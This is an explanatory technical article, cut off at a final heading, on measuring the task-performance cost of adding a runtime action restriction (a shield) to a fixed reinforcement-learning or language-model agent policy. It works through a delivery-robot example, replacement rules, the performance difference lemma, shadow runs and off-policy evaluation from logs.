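# Measuring the task-performance cost of adding a new action restriction to a deployed policy

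## How an action restriction changes a policy that is not retrained

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Today it is usually a trained model, such as a neural network that steers a car or a language model that decides which tool to call next. The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards; Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out in full. Take a driverless taxi on its way to the airport. The *state* is everything that matters about the present moment: where the car is, how fast it is going, what the traffic around it is doing. The *actions* are the options open at that moment, such as keeping the lane, braking or taking the ramp onto the freeway. Each action leads to a new state and earns a reward, say a small deduction for every minute and a large bonus for delivering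 the passenger. One trip from start to finish is an *episode*, and the total reward collected in it is the *return*. Traffic and luck vary from trip to trip, so a policy's score is its return averaged over many episodes:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and $T$ the number of steps. (Murphy's general definition also shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, which one can leave out when episodes have a known, limited length.)

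Engineers may learn that one of a taxi's actions is hazardous after the taxi has started carrying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, faced this twice in the spring of 2026. On April 20 one of its empty cars encountered a flooded stretch of road, and the company added bad-weather restrictions the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). In May, after cars had passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on better software, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

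Retraining a policy and testing the new version takes time, while a runtime rule that blocks the action can go live almost at once. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes one of the simplest such rules, a table of state-action pairs that have already led to catastrophe, which agents sharing the table may not repeat. Such a rule also works on a policy that is no longer being trained. The policy's parameters don't change, so it keeps choosing as though every action were still available. The quantity to estimate before the rule goes live is how much it will reduce the policy's task performance.

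### Before the choice or after it

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a restriction of this kind a shield and distinguish two types. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the policy choose from the full set of actions, then either allows the chosen action or replaces it. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write both as functions. The pre-shield takes a state and returns a set of actions, while the post-shield takes a state and a chosen action and returns the action that the system will execute.

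Whether a restriction is applied before or after the policy chooses an action matters a good deal during training, because replacing actions after the choice can slow exploration and blur the link between an action and its reward. A fixed policy is no longer learning, so the remaining differences are mostly practical. Applying the restriction before the choice requires a policy that accepts a list of forbidden actions or at least exposes how it ranks actions. Applying it afterward works with any policy, but the replacement may be unrelated to how the policy ranks the allowed actions.

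In both designs, the shield does not change allowed actions. If the taxi never tries to take the ramp during a trip, that trip runs as it did before, so the whole loss comes from the other trips.

A restriction often has to block more than the hazardous event. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) give the example of a car one metre from a wall, a position that is lethal only at speed. The shield has to block the acceleration that makes a collision inevitable, because blocking only the collision would be too late. They call a shield minimally interfering if it blocks an action only when allowing it would leave no way to guarantee safety afterwards. Practical restrictions tend to block more than that. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that a verification procedure may fail to prove some safe actions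 safe, and a restriction built on it blocks those too. Blocking these safe actions can lower return without improving safety.

### What happens instead of the blocked action

When a restriction blocks an action, a replacement rule determines what happens instead. The *restricted policy* is the fixed policy together with the restriction and this rule, and its return is the quantity to estimate. The choice of rule can matter as much as the block itself, because a different rule may change the return even when the policy and the forbidden action stay the same.

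One common rule is resampling. Write $m(s,a)=1$ if action $a$ is allowed in state $s$ and $m(s,a)=0$ if it is blocked. Shperberg and colleagues then give the restricted policy as

$$\pi_R(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi(a\mid s)\,m(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,m(s,a')} & \text{if some action is allowed in } s,\\[2ex] \pi_{\text{default}}(a\mid s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formula sets the blocked probabilities to zero and divides each allowed probability by the sum of the allowed ones. If the taxi's policy gives 70% to the ramp, 20% to staying on the road and 10% to turning off, blocking the ramp leaves two thirds for staying on and one third for turning off. Drawing from the original policy until an allowed action comes up produces the same probabilities, hence the name. The formula is undefined when the policy puts all its probability on blocked actions, because the denominator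 is then zero even though allowed actions exist, so in practice the default has to cover that case as well. A milder problem, which is easier to overlook, arises when the policy puts nearly all its probability on blocked actions. If it gave 99% to the ramp, the taxi now chooses only among the actions that shared the remaining 1%, and training may hardly have affected that part of the policy.

A next-best rule takes the allowed action that the policy ranks highest. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) applied this rule to agents that had already learned to play Atari games. A backup controller ignores the policy's ranking and runs a simple prepared routine, such as braking, landing or standing still. Krasowski and colleagues note that this can be the only feasible option when working out the full set of safe actions takes too long. When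 actions are numbers, such as steering angles or motor torques, the system can instead execute the allowed action closest to the one the policy chose, which Krasowski and colleagues call projection. Projection needs a sensible measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the actions are separate options.

Agents built on language models add another replacement rule, in which the system refuses the tool call and returns a message that becomes part of the agent's input. The agent can then change its plan within the episode, even though its parameters are fixed. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written company rules into checks on tool calls, reports that agents replanned in this way after violations were blocked. A driving policy that gets no such message can get stuck. If standing still replaces the blocked action and nothing else in the state changes, a deterministic policy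 picks the same blocked action at every later step.

### Unavoidable loss and adaptation loss

Four quantities are enough to describe how the restriction changes the average return. All four must use the same tasks, starting states and rewards.

- $J(\pi)$ is the fixed policy's return before the restriction.
- $J(\pi_R)$ is the restricted policy's return.
- $J^*$ is the unrestricted optimum, the best return any policy could reach with every action available.
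- $J^*_R$ is the restricted optimum, the best return any policy could reach while obeying the restriction.

The total loss is $J(\pi)-J(\pi_R)$. Subtracting the restricted optimum and adding it back splits the total in two:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_R)=\underbrace{\left[J(\pi)-J^*_R\right]}_{\text{unavoidable loss}}+\underbrace{\left[J^*_R-J(\pi_R)\right]}_{\text{adaptation loss}}$$

Suppose the taxi's policy worked well before the freeway was closed to it. Even a perfect driver now needs longer to reach the airport, and retraining under the restriction cannot recover that time. The fixed policy takes even longer because it drives to the blocked ramp before turning back to the city streets, while a policy trained with the freeway closed would take the streets from the start. The extra time spent on this detour is adaptation loss, and a better replacement rule might recover some of it without retraining.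 Murphy describes regret as the difference in expected reward between a policy and a reference policy. Adaptation loss is regret where the reference is the best policy under the restriction.

Adaptation loss cannot be negative if the restricted policy obeys the restriction, because the restricted optimum is the highest return that any policy obeying it can achieve. When every action in a state is blocked, Pranger and Könighofer fall back on the least risky actions. The shield of Giacobbe and colleagues reverts to the original policy when no safe continuation exists within its planning horizon. The restricted optimum must be computed with the same exemption, because otherwise the two returns are obtained under different rules and their difference means little.

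Unavoidable loss, despite its name, can be negative. The unrestricted optimum shows why:

$$J(\pi)-J^*_R=\left(J^*-J^*_R\right)-\left(J^*-J(\pi)\right)$$

The difference $J^*-J^*_R$ is how much the restriction lowers the best achievable return. It is never negative, because removing actions cannot raise that return. The difference $J^*-J(\pi)$ is how far the fixed policy fell short of the best achievable return before the restriction. If this second difference is larger, some policy that never takes the hazardous action would achieve a higher return than the fixed policy does with that action available.

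When the unavoidable loss is negative, the restriction improves performance only if that loss is larger in size than the adaptation loss. This can happen when the policy was choosing the blocked action by mistake and the replacement happens to be better. There was a gain in the Atari experiments, where the average reward rose marginally under the shield without further training. A restriction can also have little effect, as Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* for a task where an equally good action was easy to find.

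In the published shield demonstrations by Könighofer and colleagues, and by Pranger and Könighofer, the policy trains with the shield already in place. Its return is a lower bound on the best return achievable under the restriction, which helps in estimating the unavoidable loss. It is very little evidence of how a policy trained without the shield will perform when the shield is added later.

### Losses that the average return can hide

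A ten-minute detour on a trip to the airport may make the passenger miss the flight, but it will barely change a reward that deducts a little for each minute. Completion before a deadline therefore needs to be measured separately. Carr and colleagues mention a related problem in simulation, where an episode can be too short to ensure that the agent reaches its target. The choice of time limit can then determine how much the restriction appears to reduce performance.

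A policy can become less consistent over repeated runs while its average success rate stays the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as a separate quantity, defined by whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, use a strict measure called all-pass@$k$, the share of tasks that succeed in every one of $k$ runs. Suppose a steady policy always succeeds on five of ten tasks and always fails on the other five, while an erratic policy has an independent 50% chance of success on every run of each task. Both average 50%, but over three runs the steady policy has an all-pass@3 of 50% and the erratic one has an expected all-pass@3 of 12.5%. A replacement rule that draws actions at random can make a steady policy more erratic.

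The measurement should also include time and money. An agent that is blocked, reads the refusal and tries another route makes more calls to its model and tools, even if it finishes the task. The count should include failed attempts. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures, logs rejected tool calls along with the rest.

### Plain success and safe success

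The score from before the restriction is also a flawed baseline. Nobody knew about the hazard when the policy was deployed, so the original evaluation probably counted trips through the now-closed ramp as successes. Comparing against that score would count the loss of those trips as a drop in performance, even though nobody wants the policy to make them any more.

The remedy is to report two rates. Plain success is the share of episodes that complete the task. Safe success is the share that complete it and violate no safety condition on the way:

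$$\text{safe success}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i\,\mathbf{1}[V_i=0]$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ completes the task and 0 if not, and $V_i$ counts its violations. Levy and colleagues call this completion under policy, "policy" there meaning the written rules that an agent has to follow, and in their tests of web-browsing agents it averaged 15.0% against a plain completion rate of 24.3%. A low violation rate is no substitute. As *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) notes, a system that never acts can avoid violations without completing anything. *AeroCopilotBench* therefore also reports the share of episodes that stay safe and leave the task unfinished, which is where an overcautious restriction would show up.

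In a hypothetical set of 100 taxi trips, 80 reach the airport before the restriction, 20 of them through the closed ramp. After the restriction, 70 reach it, all by permitted roads. Judging the restriction requires both plain success, which falls from 80% to 70%, and safe success, which excludes trips through the closed ramp and rises from 60% to 70%.

Loss in safe success splits into unavoidable and adaptation loss, just as loss in return does, but the unavoidable part is zero or negative if the restriction blocks only violations. Every episode containing the hazardous action counts as a failure, so a perfect policy gains nothing from that action and loses nothing when the restriction blocks it.

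The restriction also cannot lower the fixed policy's rate of safe success, under somewhat narrower conditions. The comparison runs the same trips with and without the restriction, keeping the starting states and random events identical. A trip that was a safe success without the restriction contained no violation, so the restriction blocks nothing and the trip ends the same way. If safe success falls, the restriction may be blocking actions that the safety score does not count as violations, because they are merely risky or because a cautious verifier could not clear them. The checks may instead be using up time, or the policy may be receiving a changed input even when nothing is blocked, such as a shorter list of tools.

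## A delivery robot barred from the stairs: the loss computed exactly

In a small enough problem, a few lines of algebra give the restricted policy's return and both parts of the loss. In this constructed example, a robot carries parcels inside a building. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a delivery gives +20. From its starting point, S, the robot can walk to a junction, J (the place, not the return $J(\pi)$), or take a ramp straight to the goal. At the junction it can take the stairs, take the lift or go back to S. The operator then learns that the robot might fall on the stairs and blocks them, using resampling as the replacement rule.

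| Place | Action | Steps | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | walk to J | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S | ramp to the goal | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| J | stairs to the goal | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| J | back to S | 1 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| J | lift to the goal | 4 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The policy never takes the ramp. This made sense while the stairs were open, because the goal is two steps from S by the stairs and four by the ramp. Turning back at the junction was always a mistake, though it reduced performance only slightly.

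### The loss and its two parts

Write $V(s)$ for the average return still to come when the robot is at place $s$. Before the restriction,

$$V(\mathrm{S})=-1+V(\mathrm{J}),$$
$$V(\mathrm{J})=0.90\,(20-1)+0.08\,(-1+V(\mathrm{S}))+0.02\,(20-4).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $V(\mathrm{J})=18.76$ and $V(\mathrm{S})=17.76$. Every trip starts at S, so the fixed policy's return is 17.76.

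With the stairs blocked, the first equation stays as it was and the second becomes

$$V_R(\mathrm{J})=0.80\,(-1+V_R(\mathrm{S}))+0.20\,(20-4).$$

The solution is $V_R(\mathrm{J})=8$ and $V_R(\mathrm{S})=7$. The average trip now takes 13 steps, where it used to take a little over two.

Without the stairs, the robot's best option is the ramp, which gives a return of $20-4=16$, compared with 15 for walking to the junction and taking the lift. The total loss of 10.76 therefore consists of an unavoidable loss of $17.76-16=1.76$ and an adaptation loss of $16-7=9$. The block lowers the best achievable return by 2 points, from 18 to 16, but the unavoidable loss is slightly smaller because the fixed policy was already 0.24 short of the best.

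Without a time limit, the robot always delivers eventually, so its completion rate is 100% both before and after the block. With a 12-step deadline, only about one delivery in a million was late before the block. After the block, a robot that takes the lift on its $k$-th visit to the junction arrives after $2k+3$ steps, which gives it four chances to arrive in time. It misses all four with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%, so success falls to 59%. The whole drop is avoidable, because the ramp always takes four steps. Safe success, which excludes deliveries by the stairs, rises from 2% to 59%.

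If the episode also ends at the deadline, the restricted robot's average return is 2.49 instead of 7, because 41% of trips earn no reward and have a return of −12.

The loss can't be predicted from the original policy's return. If the policy had turned back 2% of the time and taken the lift 8% of the time, instead of 8% and 2%, its return before the block would have been almost the same, at 17.71. Its return afterward would have been 14.5, twice the actual robot's. The size of the loss depends on how the policy divides the 10% of probability not assigned to the stairs between two actions that had little effect on the return while the stairs were open.

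### Four replacement rules at the same junction

Under resampling, the robot has a one-in-five chance of taking the lift each time it reaches the junction. Other replacement rules change that chance, and the return changes with it.

| Rule at the junction | Goes back | Takes the lift | Return | Delivers within 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample among the allowed actions | 80% | 20% | 7 | 59% |
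| Go back whenever the policy draws the stairs | 98% | 2% | −83 | 8% |
| Always take the likeliest allowed action | 100% | 0% | falls without limit | 0% |
| Take the lift whenever the policy draws the stairs | 8% | 92% | 14.83 | almost 100% |

The second and third rules are both versions of next-best. Under the second, the robot still draws its actions at random, but whenever it draws the stairs, it takes the next most likely action instead. It keeps its small chance of drawing the lift and delivers after 103 steps on average. Under the third, the robot always takes the most likely allowed action. At the junction that action is to turn back, so the robot keeps returning to the junction and turning back, and it never delivers. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) calls a policy proper if it reaches the end with probability 1 from any starting state. The original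 policy is proper, but blocking the stairs and applying the third rule makes it improper.

Ranking the allowed actions by value instead of probability doesn't help if the values date from before the block. By those values, going back is worth $-1+17.76=16.76$ and the lift is worth 16. Going back looks better because the old values were computed as if the stairs would be open on the next visit. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces a blocked action with the best allowed one by learned value, but its agent is still learning and can revise its values, which a fixed policy can't do.

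*Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) reports that neural policies often get stuck in similar loops, oscillating between two positions, when they choose actions deterministically. Its search algorithm overrides the network with a simple default when an agent returns to a state it was recently in. If the default were to take the lift, this check would end the robot's loop on its second visit to the junction, for a return of 13. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) reports that language-model agents also repeat one action or alternate between two. In 21 of 24 comparisons, there was more repetition at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely output more often.

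The last rule in the table sends the robot to the lift instead of the stairs, which cuts the adaptation loss from 9 to 1.17 without retraining. Most of the remaining loss comes from going to the junction at all, which no rule that acts only at the junction can prevent. Even a robot that always took the lift from there would get 15, one point less than by the ramp.

### The performance difference lemma

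The algebra above works because the robot has only two decision points. For larger problems, a standard result about pairs of policies shows where the loss comes from. It applies because a restricted policy is itself a policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by defining a shield as a function that turns one policy into another.

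The result needs two definitions. The *advantage* of an action is how much the average return changes if the robot takes that action once and follows the original policy from then on:

$$A_\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s).$$

Here $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the average return still to come after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$, and $V_\pi(s)$ is the average return from following $\pi$ throughout. The *visit count* $n_{\pi_R}(s)$ is the average number of times per episode that the restricted policy is in state $s$. The performance difference lemma then says

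$$J(\pi_R)-J(\pi)=\sum_s n_{\pi_R}(s)\sum_a \pi_R(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the performance difference lemma for discounted rewards in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The robot's rewards are undiscounted, a case Lee and Ryu (2025) cover in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* with a version that uses expected visit counts without discounting.

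To prove this, we follow one trip under the restriction and, at each step, add the reward to the change in $V_\pi$ from the old place to the new one. Over the whole trip, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the trip's return minus $V_\pi(\mathrm{S})$, because the value at the goal is zero. On average, each step's total is the advantage of the action taken there, so the expected sum of advantages over the trip is the difference between the two policies' expected returns.

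The cancellation requires the trip to end. Lee and Ryu require the original policy's value to be zero in any state that the new policy revisits forever. The looping robot does not meet this condition because it keeps returning to S, where the original value is 17.76.

For the robot under resampling, the advantages at the junction are:

- stairs: $19-18.76=0.24$
- back to S: $16.76-18.76=-2$
- lift: $16-18.76=-2.76$

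The restricted policy's average advantage at the junction is $0.8\times(-2)+0.2\times(-2.761)=-2.152$. At S it is zero, because the policy acts there as before. Each visit to the junction ends in the lift with probability 0.2, so the robot makes $1/0.2=5$ visits per trip on average. The lemma gives $5\times(-2.152)=-10.76$, which matches the loss computed directly.

A short matrix calculation gives the visit counts when there are more states. Hansson and Wahlberg (2026), in *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, write $P$ for the probabilities of moving between the unfinished states and obtain the counts from $(I-P)^{-1}$. For the restricted robot, with S first and J second,

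$$(I-P)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row covers trips that start at S, with five visits to each place.

Hansson and Wahlberg also prove a related identity in which the reference is the best possible policy instead of the original one. Using the best policy under the restriction as the reference gives the adaptation loss alone. Walking to the junction from S loses 1 compared with taking the ramp. Turning back at the junction loses 1 compared with taking the lift, and the robot turns back on 80% of its visits, so the average loss there is 0.8 per visit. The robot visits each place five times per trip, so the adaptation loss is $5\times1+5\times0.8=9$.

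### Why old visit counts understate the loss

The lemma uses the restricted policy's visit counts, but data from before the block contain the original policy's counts. In those data the robot reaches the junction $1/0.92=1.087$ times per trip. Combining this old count with the correct average advantage gives an estimated loss of $1.087\times2.152=2.34$, less than a quarter of the true figure. The whole error comes from assuming that the robot will pass through the junction as often as it did before.

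Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) deliberately make the same substitution in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a method that trains a policy through many small updates. Their bound on the resulting error grows with the square of the largest change in action probabilities at any state, so the approximation is good when each update is small. Blocking an action that the policy chooses 90% of the time is close to the largest possible change.

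Running the changed policy would give the right counts, but we want to know the loss before running it. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, call the corresponding difficulty in training a chicken-and-egg problem, because the value estimates need to be accurate in the states the next policy will visit, and nobody has collected those states yet. Importance weighting the robot's old logs is one possible way around it.

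A cautious rollout may seem to be another. Suppose the operator enforces the block on a random share $\alpha$ of visits to the junction and leaves the stairs open on the rest. Kakade and Langford studied mixtures of this form, and their analysis shows that the change in return is proportional to $\alpha$ only while $\alpha$ is small. For the robot, the loss is

$$L(\alpha)=\frac{2.152\,\alpha}{0.92-0.72\,\alpha}.$$

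The loss per trip is 0.25 when the block is enforced on one visit in ten, 1.92 when it is enforced on half of the visits, and 10.76 when it is enforced on all of them. Extrapolating from the first figure would put the full loss at only about 2.5. Under partial enforcement, a robot that turns back will probably find the stairs open next time, so it rarely gets caught in the loop. The operator should therefore randomise enforcement by whole trip instead of by visit. The average loss over trips with the block in force from start to finish estimates the full loss without this bias.

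Old visit counts underestimate the loss when the replacement action sends the policy back to the places where it loses return. In other cases they can overestimate it. If the robot always took the lift at the junction, it would visit the junction exactly once per trip, and the old count of 1.087 would give a loss of 3.00 when the true loss is 2.76.

Unlike most real policies, the constructed robot behaves the same way on its fifth visit to the junction as on its first. A language-model agent has its earlier refusals in its input, and it may have seen few such histories in training. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that hard blocks push agents into unfamiliar histories where they make more mistakes, and that the total number of mistakes could then grow with the square of the episode's length. None of the research it covers tests this hypothesis directly. If the hypothesis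 is right, the block changes the action probabilities as well as the visit counts, and estimates from old data could be further off than they are for the robot.

### Counting blocks in a shadow run

A *shadow run* records which live or logged decisions the restriction would block, without blocking any. It is an easy and safe first measurement, but its block count has the same flaw as the old visit counts because the decisions still come from the unrestricted policy.

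In a shadow run, the robot makes an average of 1.087 visits per trip and chooses the stairs on 90% of them, so the run records 0.98 blocks per trip. It can't record more than one on any trip, because taking the stairs ends the trip. When the block is enforced, the policy still tries the stairs on 90% of its visits, but it makes five visits per trip, so the live count is 4.5 blocks per trip.

The block counts differ between the shadow run and the live system, but the intervention rates are the same. The shadow run flags 45% of decisions and the live restriction changes 45%, because decisions per trip rise from 2.17 to 10, in the same proportion as blocks. In both cases, 98% of trips have at least one block. An operator who compared only these rates would conclude that the shadow run had predicted the live system perfectly.

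The number of blocks also depends on what the system counts as one block. If it resamples by drawing repeatedly, it rejects nine draws per visit on average, so a log of every rejected draw would show 45 per trip instead of 4.5.

Language-model agents produce extra live blocks more directly, by retrying. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of formally verified guardrails for tool-using agents, recorded 271 blocked calls from one small model for 141 distinct denied actions. When the denials came with feedback, the same model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents that hit a network block averaged 10.5 denials per trial. A shadow run would miss many of these repeats, since an agent whose first call succeeds has no reason to repeat it.

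The shadow count can also be too high. Red Hat's documentation for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, describes a program that tries to read a forbidden directory. The program may stop at the first denial when enforcement is on, but in log-only mode it continues and can trigger further denials by trying to read the files inside.

Even a correct live count is a poor measure of the return lost to a restriction. For comparison, suppose the robot travels down a hallway ten steps long with two equally fast lanes, and at each step it moves forward in the left or the right lane with equal probability. A restriction that closes the left lane blocks an average of five moves per trip, more than the 4.5 at the stairs. The return is still $20-10=10$, because moving in the right lane has an advantage of zero at every step, which makes every term in the lemma zero.

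## Estimating the loss from logs recorded before the restriction

Suppose the operator has to estimate the loss before running the delivery robot with the stairs blocked, using only a log of deliveries made with the stairs open. This is off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the return of one policy from data that another policy collected. A restriction is a favourable case because the new policy is just the old one plus a rule. If the log records the probability that the policy gave to each action, the operator can calculate how much more or less likely each logged episode would have been under the restriction.

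### Weighting the logged episodes

Importance weighting, also called importance sampling, multiplies each logged return by that ratio. For episode $i$ with return $G_i$,

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_R(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat J(\pi_R)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,G_i.$$

The environment's probabilities, such as the chance of finding the lift busy, are the same under both policies and cancel, so the operator does not need a model of the building. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), which applies the method to online advertising, points out that weighting requires knowledge only of the part of the system that changes.

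Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gave to blocked actions at some decision. Under resampling, the ratio is 0 if the robot took a blocked action, which gives the whole episode a weight of 0, and $1/(1-p)$ if it took an allowed one. The remaining episodes therefore count for more, which compensates for those with zero weight. If the policy would never have chosen a blocked action at a decision, $p=0$ and the episode's weight doesn't change.

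The *effective sample size* measures how much data remains. It is the number of equally weighted episodes that would give roughly the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

The average weight is 1, so the effective sample size is $n$ divided by the mean squared weight. For a single decision where the policy chooses a blocked action with probability $p$, the weight is $1/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. The mean squared weight is therefore $1/(1-p)$, and the effective sample size is $n(1-p)$. Over $H$ similar decisions the factors multiply, which gives $n(1-p)^H$. If a policy chooses a blocked action 5% of the time and each episode has 50 decisions, the effective sample size is about 8% of the number of logged episodes.

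### Ten thousand deliveries worth two

The robot is a much harder case because $p$ is 0.9 at the junction, so every decision there other than taking the stairs multiplies the weight by 10. With the 12-step deadline, the exact calculation gave 59% on-time deliveries after the block. A restricted robot that has turned back four times can no longer arrive in time, so only the first four junction decisions matter. The operator counts an episode as late after the fourth turn back, whatever the robot did next in the log.

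| First four decisions at the junction | Expected number in 10,000 logged episodes | Weight | Share of episodes after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift on the first visit | 200 | 10 | 20% |
| Back once, then lift | 16 | 100 | 16% |
| Back twice, then lift | 1.3 | 1,000 | 13% |
| Back three times, then lift | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Back four times (late) | 0.4 | 10,000 | 41% |
| Stairs at some point | 9,782 | 0 | 0% |

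The weights give the right answer on average, but only about 2.2% of episodes never use the stairs, and the most important of these are far rarer. Late deliveries will make up 41% of the total after the block, yet about two in three logs won't contain any episode that represents them.

The mean squared weight is 5,266, so the 10,000 logged episodes provide about as much information as two episodes run under the restriction. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which usually reduces the variance but introduces some bias. If the log contains no late episode, this variant estimates the robot's success rate as 100%.

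The log may also be less informative than it appears. Suppose it contains 200, 16 and 1 episodes of the first three kinds and none of the next two. The effective sample size computed from their weights is about 18, which is too high because the log lacks the episodes whose weights would have lowered it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) demonstrates the same failure in a small simulated problem. The exact variance of the weights grew by a factor of about 1.43 with each extra decision and reached 5.8 billion at 64 decisions. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 decisions than at 32, which is impossible for the true variance.

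The average weight is a more useful check, since it should be close to 1. In the robot's log it is 0.46, so the log is missing more than half of what the restricted robot would do.

Up to six junction decisions fit into 12 steps, and weighting every reward by all six would raise the mean squared weight to about 337,000. Per-decision importance sampling reduces the variance by weighting each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, since later ones can't affect it.

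The operator can also bound the contribution of the rare episodes instead of estimating it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* discards episodes whose weights exceed a limit, then calculates the least and most they could have contributed. For the robot, discarding weights above 100 leaves the first two rows of the table, which make up 36% of restricted episodes and are all on time. Anywhere from none to all of the other 64% could be on time, so the success rate lies between 36% and 100%, before allowing for sampling error. This interval is wide, but it contains the true value.

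The same log is worth more under a replacement rule that has the robot take the lift whenever it draws the stairs. The ratio is then $0.92/0.02=46$ for the lift and 1 for turning back, and the 10,000 logged episodes are worth about 217.

### Rare actions and missing actions

These problems all come from variance, and in principle more logs would fix them. Resampling only redistributes probability among actions that the random policy already took, so the data includes every action the restricted robot would take.

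A deterministic policy leaves no such data. If the robot had always taken the stairs at the junction, the logs of ten million deliveries would contain no data about the lift. The data is also missing when a backup controller performs a manoeuvre that the policy never tried, even if the policy is random.

For language-model agents, whether the ordinary weights apply depends on how the system handles a blocked tool call. If it silently redraws the call, they apply, but the operator may have to query the model many times at each logged step to estimate $p$, because many different texts can amount to the same call. If it returns a refusal message, they don't apply, because the agent continues from a history that contains the refusal, and no episode logged before the restriction contains such a message.

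Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, studied missing actions in problems with one decision per episode, such as choosing which product to recommend. They proved that the resulting error is a bias, which more data cannot remove. The estimate falls short by the expected reward of the missing actions, because importance weighting in effect gives those actions a reward of zero. The harm depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. In one of their tests, moving the scale from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 made policies trained with plain weighting perform much worse, although the task was the same. For the robot, a return of zero would mean a delivery that took 20 steps.

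They also showed that the expected average weight is less than 1 by exactly the probability that the new policy gives to missing actions. Checking the average weight is therefore useful here too, but in a finite log this check can't distinguish a missing action from a very rare one.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested three remedies, using image-classification and credit-card data from which they removed actions:

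- *Forbid the missing actions.* The new policy may choose only actions that the log contains, with their probabilities rescaled. This removes the bias, but it performed poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action.
- *Fill in their rewards.* One version assumes the worst possible reward and another predicts the reward from similar cases. Prediction tended to do better, until the researchers withheld some of the model's inputs and its accuracy fell.
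- *Limit how far the new policy may rely on them.* This did well on both datasets and didn't depend on a reward model.

Their aim was to train a good new policy, whereas the operator has to evaluate one that is already fixed. For the operator, the first and third remedies therefore amount to choosing a replacement rule that keeps to actions the policy has taken before, which makes the loss easier to estimate. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that changing the target in this way can be sensible but answers a different question. If the rule can't change, the only remaining remedy is to fill in rewards.

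Prediction can also give a range instead of a single figure. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume a limit on how fast expected reward changes between similar cases, and derive upper and lower bounds for the part the log doesn't cover. Their bounds were tighter than those without this assumption, but someone still has to justify the limit, which would be hard for a lift that might be out of order.

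Other data may fill the gap directly. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (Kato and Kaneko, 2020) combines logs from successive versions of a policy, so that an action missing from one batch can appear in another. An operator who kept the logs of an earlier, less capable robot might find many lift rides in them. The method assumes that the environment stayed the same between versions, and it covers only single decisions. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses the log for actions it covers well and runs new trials only for the others. For a restriction, the new trials could involve sending the robot to the lift a few dozen times under supervision.

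The loss is easier to estimate if the logs were collected with later evaluation in mind. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies how to collect logs for evaluating other policies later, and describes a trade-off between choosing high-reward actions and covering the actions a future policy may take. A robot that had occasionally taken the lift would have been slightly slower, but the loss from the restriction would have been much easier to estimate from its logs.

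Actions missing from the log also distort the split between unavoidable loss and adaptation loss. The robot never took the ramp, so its log can't show that the ramp gives a return of 16. The best restricted policy visible in the log walks to the junction and takes the lift, for a return of 15. An operator who mistook that policy for the restricted optimum would put the unavoidable loss at 2.76 instead of 1.76 and the adaptation loss at 8 instead of 9.

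### Learning a model from the log

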